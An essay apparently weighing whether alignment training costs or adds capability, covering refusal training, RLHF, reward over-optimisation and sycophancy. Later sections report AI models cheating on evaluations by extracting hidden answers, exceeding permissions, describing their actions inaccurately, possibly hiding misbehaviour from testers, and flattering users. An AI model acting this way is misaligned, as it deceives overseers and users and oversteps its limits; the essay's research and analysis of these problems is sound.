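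| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after short, fixed refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after reasoned refusals | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on the short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it removed more reasoning ability than the model's reasoning training had added. Ten minutes of this training on eight processors left the model worse at reasoning than the Qwen model it came from. Training on the reasoned refusals did much less damage, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions.

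AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40.0% to 13.3% is a difference of eight correct answers. MATH500 is more reliable because it has 500 problems. Correct answers on it fell from 458 to 244, a drop far too large to be due to chance.

Two other reasoning models made from the same Qwen model each lost about 15 points on GPQA after training on the short refusals. After training on the reasoned refusals, LIMO-32B lost 8 points and became no safer, with harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only 1 point, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suspect it lost so little because another DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain reasoning, which made the reasoning close to what this model would have written anyway.

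Some of the requests classed as harmful in this experiment were mild. One asked for the f-word in Spanish. The original s1.1-32B reasoned for more than 700 words and found it. After training on the reasoned refusals, the model still tried to answer but no longer got the word right.

### Refusals in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the suspicion about familiar text directly in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They trained s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B, on 1,000 short, fixed refusals. Its average score on four tests of reasoning and knowledge fell from 57.8% to 18.5%.

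For a second run, they first had the model rewrite each piece of reasoning and each refusal in its own words. They kept the original text wherever a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the task instead of doing it. After training on the rewritten refusals, the model averaged 48.7%. Its average safety score was 96.3%, compared with 99.5% after training on the originals. For s1.1-32B, the original refusals lowered the average from 68.4% to 47.0%, and the rewritten ones lowered it to 60.1%.

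The model learned to refuse the same questions in both runs, so most of the damage must have come from how the refusals were written. It is less clear that unfamiliarity was the problem, because rewriting also turned a thousand copies of one short template into a thousand different texts, and the variety may have helped. On STAR-1, a set of refusals with more careful reasoning, rewriting raised the average only from 40.7% to 44.1%.

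When the researchers increased the number of original refusals from 100 to 600, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. When they kept the number at 600 and raised the rewritten share from none to all, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. Both series include a run with 600 refusals and none rewritten, but its accuracy was 16.4% in one series and 29.0% in the other. A difference of a dozen points may therefore mean little in these experiments, though both trends are about three times as large.

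A model may need far fewer than 1,000 examples to learn to refuse. Ten short refusals raised the average safety score of s1.1-7B from 38.3% to 89.3%, and ten examples from STAR-1 raised it to 98.2%, about the same as the full set. Xie and colleagues infer that the model already knew which requests were harmful and that the training only activated this knowledge, which is the redirection view applied to safety. If they are right, most of the examples in a large refusal set add very little safety. However, the ten-example comparison measured only safety and over-refusal, so it doesn't show that such training preserves capability, and the models refused many harmless requests.

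The most encouraging result came from a lighter form of training, which updated only a small set of added parameters at a fifth of the learning rate. With rewritten refusals, s1.1-7B scored 98.7% on safety and 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above its starting reasoning score. With the original refusals, the same training didn't change any of the three safety scores, so we can't use this run to compare how much each kind of refusal reduces reasoning. The result with rewritten refusals does show that a reasoning model can learn to refuse without a measured loss in reasoning.

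It is also unclear whether the worst scores measure a loss of ability. After training on the short refusals, s1.1-7B solved 10.2% of the MATH500 problems, down from 81.4%. Xie and colleagues noticed that the trained models used stock phrases such as "I should not answer this question", and they attribute the small word overlap with the original model's MATH500 answers to this. If so, some of the drop comes from refusals. The user gets no solution either way, but the model may still be able to solve those problems.

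### How a training step damages another skill

A language model uses the same parameters to solve equations, translate French and refuse to help someone plan a poisoning, so changing them for one purpose can affect the others. Neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones in sequence, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Unfamiliar text makes this worse because it moves the parameters further. At each token, training pushes with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model already gave the true token. The push is therefore 0.1 for a token the model gave a probability of 0.9, and 0.99 for one it gave 0.01. A refusal in the model's own style consists mostly of tokens to which it already gave high probability, so the model can learn it with small changes.

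The direction of the changes matters as well. The gradient of a loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases, and training moves the parameters a small distance against it. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the safety loss, $g_r$ the gradient of the reasoning loss and $\eta$ the size of the step. A safety step then changes the reasoning loss by approximately

$$-\eta \, \langle g_s, g_r \rangle$$

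where the brackets mean that we multiply the two gradients entry by entry and add up the results. If the gradients point in broadly opposite directions, the sum is negative, the reasoning loss rises and the model gets worse at reasoning.

Take a model with only two parameters, and let $g_r = (1, 0)$, $g_s = (-0.5, 1)$ and $\eta = 0.1$. The sum is −0.5, so the step adds 0.05 to the reasoning loss. It also takes about 0.125 off the safety loss. The two goals conflict only over the first parameter. We can remove the conflict by projection, which subtracts the part of $g_s$ that opposes $g_r$:

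$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r \rangle)}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r = (-0.5, 1) + 0.5 \times (1, 0) = (0, 1)$$

A step along this new direction leaves the reasoning loss unchanged and lowers the safety loss by 0.1, which is four fifths of the original safety gain.

This calculation assumes that the loss changes linearly over one step. If the loss has a curvature of up to 1, each projected step can still add up to 0.005 to the reasoning loss, and ten such steps could raise it as much as the one we avoided. Projection also protects only the skills whose gradients someone has computed.

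Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried projection on ordinary chat models in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on demonstrations from a set of 10,000 safety examples, which raised its score on StrongReject, a test of refusing harmful requests, from 44.8 to 90.5. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 73.5 to 72.0, and its GPQA score did not change. The reasoning models' losses were far larger. However, Qwen's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, fell from 64.3 to 57.3, and following instructions is one of the main purposes of alignment training. Llama 3.1 8B's IFEval score fell even more, from 67.3 to 43.3, after demonstrations and preference training together.

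To protect the older skills, the researchers computed gradients on a few hundred examples of helpful and truthful answers, then removed the part of each safety update that lay along those gradients. Qwen's IFEval score recovered to 63.0 and its MMLU score to 73.2, while its StrongReject score fell to 87.4. The recovery suggests that conflicting gradients had caused much of the decline. However, the score on AdvGLUE, which tests robustness to misleading changes in wording, had dropped from 77.6 to 69.5 and recovered only to 69.7. Neither set of protected examples covered that skill. Sun, Zhang and colleagues do not claim that gradient conflict explains the whole decline, and they list the choice of data and optimiser settings among the other possible causes.

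### Training safety and reasoning together

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined projection with joint training, which trains a model on refusal and reasoning in the same updates. They also chose the reasoning examples that conflicted least with the safety gradient, so that projection had less to remove. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. The five-test average rose from 45.9 to 47.4 for the 1.5-billion-parameter version and from 73.4 to 73.8 for the 14-billion-parameter version.

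The researchers describe the safety tax as effectively eliminated, but the averages support this better than the individual tests do. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 39.8 to 33.7 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 67.7 to 64.6 on MMLU. The models were also getting extra practice in mathematics and coding, and gains from that practice may have offset losses from the safety training in the averages. Keeping the practice but leaving out the measures against gradient conflict lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 93.1 to 90.6 on MATH500 and from 33.7 to 32.5 on LiveCodeBench, so those measures seem to have helped, but only a little.

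Developers can also start alignment earlier, so that it does not depend entirely on a late stage that overwrites older skills. *Alignment Pretraining* trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, adding about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. When choosing between an aligned and a misaligned action, the base models chose the misaligned one 45% of the time without these documents and 9% with them. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit.

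As mentioned earlier, the models scored 2 to 4 points lower on seven benchmarks. The documents were added to the ordinary text, so the drop did not come from training on less of it. Chance is harder to rule out, because two runs of the same recipe might differ by a couple of points, and repeating a run is expensive at about 20,000 processor-hours.

### Alignment or any narrow training

Forgetting and gradient conflict are not specific to training on refusals or raters' preferences. If they explain the tax, any training on a narrow set of examples should do similar damage, and there is evidence that it does. In the *Safety Tax* experiment, reasoning training that had nothing to do with safety made the model less inclined to refuse and raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. The model's reasoning then got worse when it was trained to refuse.

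Reasoning training can even damage other abilities. Xie and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model from which s1.1-7B was trained. Reasoning training had raised its MATH500 score from 19.2% to 81.4% but halved its score on MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subjects, from 57.4% to 28.7%. Part of that fall may come from the test's limit of 5,000 tokens for reasoning and answer combined, since a model that reasons at length can run out before it answers.

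Ordinary instruction tuning has shown the same pattern. *Disperse-Then-Merge* (2024) reports that scores on knowledge and reasoning tests tend to fall late in training, probably in part because of biases in the data. Training several models on different portions of the data and merging them reduced the decline.

So this evidence offers little support for the idea that truthfulness or restraint inherently conflicts with ability. A cleaner test would be to train a reasoning model on a thousand short, fixed answers about something harmless, such as train times, and see whether its math performance drops as much.

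Whether a model loses capability because it learns to refuse or because it was fine-tuned clumsily may not matter much to users. As long as developers align models by fine-tuning them, the side effects of fine-tuning are also side effects of alignment. The distinction matters a great deal to developers, though, because they would have to choose between a safe model and a capable one if refusing itself were the cause. Clumsy fine-tuning is an engineering problem, and they already know how to solve part of it.

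### From small experiments to commercial models

The largest losses come from conditions that a company would have good reason to avoid. Huang and colleagues describe their procedure as a simplified version of how developers produce a reasoning model. They trained the model to refuse in a separate final stage that changed all the parameters and included no mathematics. DeepSeek, whose R1 model inspired the procedure, describes a final stage that trains for helpfulness and harmlessness while continuing to refine the model's reasoning. Mixing in pretraining text had repaired most of InstructGPT's losses, so an experiment without this mixing probably overstates the alignment tax.

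The starting model makes a large difference too. Xie and colleagues found that training on STAR-1 lowered the MATH500 score of s1.1-7B by 27 points, from 81.4% to 54.3%. Sun, Liu and colleagues found that it lowered the score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by only about 2 points, from 92.8% to 90.4%. Since the loss varied this much between two reasoning models of about the same size, both made from Qwen models, no single figure for the safety tax can be right for models in general.

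The losses also occur outside academic experiments. InstructGPT was a commercial product from a company that wanted to avoid losing capability, and some of its losses remained after the company tried to fix them. Sun, Liu and colleagues also applied their method to the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3. That is a small loss on one test, but the method was designed to prevent such losses. Most of the other experiments used models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and the effect of alignment can depend on size.

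Outsiders see only the finished version of most commercial models, so they cannot compare it with one that had all the same training except refusal training. The developers could make that comparison and publish it, much as OpenAI published InstructGPT's scores next to GPT-3's in 2022.

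## The case that alignment adds to capability

Several of the largest capability losses from alignment training appeared in models that are small by commercial standards. In two early experiments at Anthropic, the same alignment method lowered the scores of small models and raised those of large ones, so these losses may be partly due to model size.

Some people go further and argue that alignment is part of being capable. Most requests leave a lot unsaid. A manager who asks for a shorter version of a report expects it to keep the conclusions, and an engineer who asks a model to make a failing test pass doesn't want it to delete the test. A model that misses these expectations has failed at the task, even if its output took great skill. The Anthropic results support only the weaker claim that alignment can raise test scores. The stronger claim depends more on recent work with agents, which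 are models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out long tasks.

### A prompt that helped large models

Askell and colleagues got their bonus from a prompt alone. Two of them wrote its fourteen conversations, totaling 4,600 words, before the team had built any tests, and they did not tune the text to raise scores. The prompt helped only the two largest models on programming problems. These problems came from HumanEval, which OpenAI used to test Codex, and from QuixBugs, a bug-fixing challenge that the team turned into an exercise in writing functions.

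A prompt can help a model only if the model picks up what the prompt implies. A large model can probably infer from these conversations that the assistant is competent and so should write correct code. The prompt's effect on toxic language also depended on model size. Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text than smaller ones, and when the opening words were toxic, the prompt reduced toxicity most in the larger models.

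Since the prompt left the parameters alone, it cannot have trained a new skill into the large models. Askell and colleagues then built its effect into the parameters by a method they call context distillation, which trains a model to minimise

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_0(X \mid C) \,\|\, p_\theta(X)\right)$$

Here $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is ordinary text, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model in training. The trained model learns to make the same predictions without the prompt that the original model would make with it.

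Training on the conversations themselves would have a different effect. Suppose $C$ is the list of numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model trained on the list learns that such lists are common, but it doesn't predict that the next text will begin with 64.

On many tests, context distillation worked about as well as the prompt. Both slightly lowered scores on Lambada, and people who compared the two in conversation preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time. So a model can get much of the benefit from training that only imitates the effect of a prompt.

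### RLHF at different sizes

A few months later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether training on human preferences would also produce a bonus. They used models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers held conversations, mostly with 52-billion-parameter models, and chose between two answers at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful answer. In others they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, which the reward model learned to score lower. Helpfulness and harmlessness partly conflict, since a refusal is harmless but often unhelpful.

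Bai and colleagues tested the models on general knowledge, common sense, science questions, trivia and story completion. RLHF lowered the small models' scores, a loss the researchers call a "severe" alignment tax. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved on every test except TriviaQA when the prompt contained no worked examples, and scored about the same as before RLHF when it did. The researchers ask whether alignment training compromises the capabilities of large models, and answer with "an almost-categorical no".

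They offer two possible reasons why size matters. The first is that larger models forget less when they learn something new, as earlier research had found. The second is that the feedback data came from 52-billion-parameter models, so the text was closer to what the largest models write than to what the small ones write. The second explanation fits Xie and colleagues' later finding that refusals in a model's own words do less damage to its reasoning.

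Bai and colleagues warn that researchers who study only small models could reach the wrong conclusions about large ones. But how developers train a model evidently matters at least as much as its size. The s1.1-32B model lost about half its average reasoning score after training on short, fixed refusals, even though it was larger than the 13-billion-parameter model that gained from RLHF.

The results also conflict with those for InstructGPT. RLHF lowered InstructGPT's score on HellaSwag until OpenAI mixed in pretraining text, whereas the large Anthropic models improved on HellaSwag without it. Anthropic did not test its models on translation, or on SQuAD and DROP, the reading tests on which InstructGPT's losses were hardest to repair. Bai and colleagues' claim that their trained models did better on "virtually all evaluations" therefore does not cover the skills most likely to suffer.

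Standard tests may understate what an RLHF model can do, because RLHF concentrates the model's probability on a narrower range of answers. If a test requires a rigid format that the model would rarely use, all the permitted answers may be improbable, and small differences in their probabilities decide the score. Bai and colleagues expected that future evaluations would need to rely more on written answers and on conversations with people.

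### Better without examples, level with them

That the gain appeared only in zero-shot tests suggests that RLHF mainly made existing abilities easier to reach.

Suppose a base model has learned the answers to 70% of the questions on a test, but without worked examples it correctly identifies the task only 80% of the time. Ignoring lucky guesses, it scores 56%. RLHF raises the identification rate to 95%, which raises the score to 66.5%. When the prompt includes a few questions with their answers, both versions identify the task almost every time and score about 70%. If RLHF had instead taught the model new facts, raising the share of answers it has learned to 75%, the RLHF version would still score 5 points higher when both versions had examples.

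The actual results resemble the case in which knowledge stays the same, but they don't prove that it did. Few-shot scores could also stay level if the training added some abilities and damaged others about equally. Still, the simplest reading is that RLHF partly replaces worked examples in the prompt. This is valuable because few users write out example questions and answers before asking their own.

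Programming was a harder test because the crowdworkers' conversations contained very little code. Bai and colleagues applied the usual RLHF on ordinary conversations to models that had received extra training on Python. This lowered the small models' scores on HumanEval and raised the large models' scores.

They also gave the 52-billion-parameter models up to 100 attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed. They tried ten combinations of sampling settings for the versions with and without RLHF and kept the best result for each number of attempts. The RLHF version stayed ahead even at 100 attempts.

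If RLHF had only made fairly likely solutions more likely, its lead should have nearly disappeared after 100 attempts, because a model that solves a problem on 5% of independent attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100. Any lead that remains must come largely from problems that the base code model would almost never solve when asked in the ordinary way.

This is not good evidence of a new ability, because a prompt worked slightly better than RLHF. The researchers put a few conversations with a helpful assistant, including a couple of coding examples, before each problem, and the base code model then outscored the RLHF version at many of the attempt counts tested. The coding examples gave the base model task-specific help but did not change its parameters, so it could already solve those problems even though it had failed in a hundred ordinary attempts. Tests that rely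 on repeated sampling can therefore miss a latent ability that a good prompt would reveal.

RLHF also failed to stop models from copying bugs, a problem that Chen and colleagues had found in Codex. When the prompt contained buggy code, models trained with RLHF to be helpful in conversation did no better than the base code models, even after the researchers tried different sampling settings. We would expect a well-aligned model to have an advantage here.

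### GPT-4's exam results

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports a similar comparison on a much more capable model. On the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version averaged 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that RLHF had not substantially changed the model's capability.

The individual exams moved much more than the average did.

| Exam | Questions | Base model | After RLHF |
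|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| AMC 12 (school mathematics competition) | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% |
| Advanced Sommelier (theory) | 385 | 74.8% | 77.1% |

After RLHF, scores fell on 15 exams and rose on 13. Many of the large changes involve few questions. The model got three more questions right on AMC 12 and four fewer in microeconomics. On the medical exam, which is much longer, it got about 34 fewer right. That looks more like a real loss, though chance could still explain some of it.

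The average gives a 25-question exam as much weight as one with over a thousand questions. If we weight every question equally instead, the two versions are still practically level, with the RLHF version getting about seven fewer right out of more than 3,300.

OpenAI gave both versions five worked examples with explanations and had them write their own explanation before choosing each answer. The comparison is therefore closer to a measure of latent capability than of default performance. It found little difference between the versions, which agrees with the few-shot results of Bai and colleagues. OpenAI did not compare the versions on essays and other free-response questions, where an alignment bonus would have been easiest to see, because its method probably favoured a model that could follow instructions.

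More recent work suggests that reinforcement learning can sometimes do more than improve access to abilities a model already has. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), researchers used it to train a model on mathematics problems, and the model solved more of them both on one attempt and within 32 attempts. Its average on six other benchmarks hardly changed, whereas training on written solutions lowered it by 4 to 8 points. But this training was for mathematical ability, so the result doesn't show that training for helpfulness or restraint would have the same effect.

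### The argument for a negative tax

Some alignment researchers call an alignment bonus a negative alignment tax. Advocates of the idea think the tax can go below zero, the level people usually assume is the best possible. They expect some alignment techniques to make a system so much more useful that even a company with no interest in safety would adopt them.

RLHF is the advocates' main example. AI companies adopted it widely because customers strongly prefer models trained with it, and concern about catastrophe was probably not the main reason. The advocates argue that if commercial pressure will produce ever more powerful AI anyway, researchers should look for techniques that use this pressure to improve safety. Some hope for systems that consider other people's interests when planning, much as people do, on the theory that an agent needs this ability to cooperate well.

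Much of the disagreement is about which model to use as the baseline. RLHF trains a model to follow instructions and also to refuse some of them. The result is far more useful than a base model, but it may be less useful, at least to people whose requests it refuses, than a model trained just as hard to be helpful and not trained to refuse. Critics therefore credit the gain to the helpfulness training and count the refusals as a loss. They also point out that alignment can have an opportunity cost, even if it improves the model, when a company could have gained more capability by spending the same money on something else.

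A related objection is that usefulness and alignment overlap too much for a comparison between aligned and base models to tell us much about an alignment tax. A model that doesn't follow instructions is neither useful nor aligned, so training it to follow them will improve both. We would learn more by comparing the best work each version can do. If a base model occasionally wrote expert-level code, while its aligned version reliably wrote beginner-level code, most people would say that alignment had made the model less capable. The experiments by Bai and colleagues come close to this comparison. The RLHF version beat the base code model over repeated attempts but lost narrowly to it when the base model had a good prompt, so the results show neither a large tax nor a large bonus.

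Other critics accept that alignment research has increased capability but consider this dangerous. The essay *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers did much to advance AI over the past decade, helping the three leading companies push toward more powerful systems in the name of safety. It concludes that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has therefore lost most of its meaning. On this account, capability gained through alignment benefits chatbot users but also shortens the time society has to prepare for more dangerous systems.

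### When the task has limits

The claim that alignment is part of capability is most plausible for agents. An agent may work for hours without supervision, and its user cares about how it reaches the goal. If someone asks an agent to write software that passes a set of hidden tests, they want software that works. An agent that finds the tests and copies the expected answers hasn't written working software.

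METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 50% of the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test set as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

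METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. By this definition, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

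| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measure of the model's capabilities. From other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and from the long-term trend in AI, it judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors in software and research. The figure of 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer, and below Claude Mythos. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions.)

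Counting cheating as failure makes alignment part of the measurement. If a later version of GPT-5.6 Sol had the same programming skill but cheated less, its time horizon could rise, because it would properly solve some of the tasks it had cheated on before. That would be an improvement for someone who needs working software.

But the same scoring rule makes 11.3 hours a poor estimate of the model's latent capability. When a model cheats on a task, METR doesn't learn whether it could have solved the task honestly. Discarding those attempts doesn't help much, because it leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR also believes the prompt and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might bring out honest solutions that the model could already produce. Finding a hidden flaw in a test environment also takes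 skill, even though it doesn't help the person who set the task.

### More persistent and less obedient

OpenAI faced a more serious version of the problem three months later. On 28 September 2026, it confirmed that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model sometimes exceeded its permissions without checking with the user, and it did not always describe its actions accurately. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor.

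Yet the model had become better at finishing difficult work. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, it showed less of what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. It also sometimes used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. None of the press accounts gives test scores, so the size of either change is unclear.

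According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had to weigh making the model more persistent against keeping it from taking unsafe or unauthorised actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the choice as a trade-off.

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to reconcile the March accounts, but a week of bank records is missing. A lazy agent gives up. An overly persistent one finds a colleague's password in another folder, logs in to the bank and downloads the records. The bookkeeper would probably want the agent to finish what it can and ask for the missing week. That response is both persistent and obedient, but it takes some of the bookkeeper's time, and an agent that asks about every small obstacle is of little use. There is therefore a trade-off between overstepping and interrupting the user, although a model with better judgement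 about when to ask could do less of both.

People who see alignment and capability as separate can cite GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Astra as examples of capability without alignment. OpenAI saw models get worse at respecting limits as they got better at complex tasks, which we wouldn't expect if alignment were simply part of capability. Mint also reports that the UK AI Security Institute found the released GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

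Advocates of the stronger claim can answer that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse at the job its users would have given it, which was to work within limits. This is a reasonable way to judge a product, and OpenAI judged this one unfit to release. But if we define capability so that every unauthorised action counts as incompetence, alignment adds to capability by definition. We would then need another word for the skill that lets an agent break into a system it was told to leave alone, which is the skill that makes a misaligned agent dangerous.

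A weaker version of the claim seems right to me. Alignment improves default performance whenever a task has limits that the user cares about, and the longer an agent works alone, the more of these limits it is likely to meet. A more skilled model doesn't automatically respect them, plausibly because of how models are trained. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but it is much harder to check automatically whether an agent did only what its user would have allowed. Training that rewards only passing the tests can teach a model to get past obstacles, including those that someone put there on purpose.

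A model that behaves better in tests is also not always better aligned. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to notice. It warned that if future models show far less of this misbehaviour, they may have learned to avoid detection, and that outside testers could not rule this out without deep access to a company's internal systems.

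## The case that alignment redirects models toward approval instead of need

A model that learns to misbehave only where testers can't see it has learned what testers approve of. Some critics think all training on human preferences has a milder version of this problem. They accept that such training redirects abilities the model already had, but think it directs them toward winning approval instead of meeting users' needs. The reward comes from people who judge answers, often quickly and on subjects they know little about, and these people sometimes approve of answers that are false or don't work.

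On this view, raters' strong preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 can't show that InstructGPT met its users' needs, because OpenAI trained it to win raters' approval and then used that approval to judge whether the training had worked.

### From a need to a trained model

Suppose a woman about to put her savings into a café asks a model to polish the wording of her business plan. She most needs to hear that the rent is higher than her expected revenue, but she doesn't ask about that because she hasn't noticed the problem.

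The person who makes a request may also want something that is bad for the person who reads the answer. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a company that builds a product on the model and wants people to use the product for as long as possible.

Next, a rater compares two answers to the request. In one, the model polishes the plan. In the other, it questions the rent first. The rater doesn't know the woman, has other comparisons to get through and may well prefer the answer that does exactly what she asked. To save money, OpenAI had only one rater judge most of the InstructGPT comparisons. The instructions given to raters can also introduce errors. For instance, OpenAI's instruction to reward humility probably helped teach InstructGPT to hedge about what a cannonball would do to a pumpkin, although the pumpkin would very likely explode.

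The reward model then learns to predict these judgements. OpenAI's reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters whose judgements they were trained on, which is about as often as those raters agreed with one another. If raters tend to like long, confident answers, a reward model can predict many of their choices from length and tone without evaluating which answer is better.

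Finally, reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable, including those that score highly only because the reward model is mistaken.

### When a higher reward stops helping

Researchers call it over-optimisation when training exploits the reward model's mistakes. It is expensive to study with people, who would have to judge new answers at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a "gold" reward model in place of the raters. They optimised answers against a second reward model, the proxy, which only approximated the gold one. A simple formula predicted the gold score during reinforcement learning:

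$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, $\alpha$ reflects how much the early movement helps, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The gold score rises to a peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, then falls back to its starting value of zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is $e$ times as far out. Since the divergence is the square of $d$, the whole gain is gone at about 7.4 times the divergence at which the score peaked. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when the divergence is 7.4 and returns to zero when it is 55, if the formula holds that far out.

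The KL penalty can keep a model from diverging too far, but in these experiments it did not measurably raise the gold score that the model reached at a given divergence.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a newer law that accounts for how much preference data went into the reward model. The law fits their results closely, and they too start from the observation that performance can level off or get worse past a certain divergence.

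Bai and colleagues looked for over-optimisation by splitting a set of real human comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They trained language models against one reward model and scored the answers with the other. The two reward models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, so the language model was probably exploiting mistakes specific to that reward model. Larger reward models were less prone to this.

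The researchers acknowledge that this test can miss errors both reward models share. Both halves came from the same pool of crowdworkers, and if most of them liked flattery, both reward models would reward it. When the researchers asked crowdworkers to judge versions of the model from different points in training, the model improved, but the ratings didn't match the reward model's predictions.

In an earlier version of the project, over-optimisation led many of the models to recommend therapy or other professional help whenever someone expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores still had room to rise. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help partly fixed the problem.

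Apart from the crowdworkers' ratings, these experiments compare one automatic score with another. They don't show whether the people who supply the judgements prefer what users need, and even a reward model that predicted those judgements perfectly would reproduce their mistakes.

### Agreement as a selling point

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) studied what raters reward, using helpfulness comparisons collected by Bai and colleagues. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or useful. GPT-4 compared the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these features. On new pairs, the statistical model was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward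 model trained on the same data.

Other things being equal, raters favoured truthful answers, but they also favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted their choices. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. The bias is small in any one comparison, but reinforcement learning can keep pushing a model toward agreeing with users for as long as agreement raises the reward.

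When a user is wrong, an accurate answer has to disagree with them. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant from 2023. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure probably overstates the problem, because the corrections gave no reasons and the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer. On the hardest misconceptions, however, the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time.

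Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to choose the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. A user who believes the misconception might be harder to persuade than these workers, who didn't necessarily believe it.

Assistants of the time behaved much as we would expect from such a reward. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could lower an assistant's accuracy by up to 27%. In another test, researchers asked for analyses of famous poems but named the wrong poets. An assistant that could correctly identify John Donne as the author of "Song" still wrote about it as Sylvia Plath's when the user attributed it to her, so the user got a wrong answer even though the assistant was capable of giving the right one.

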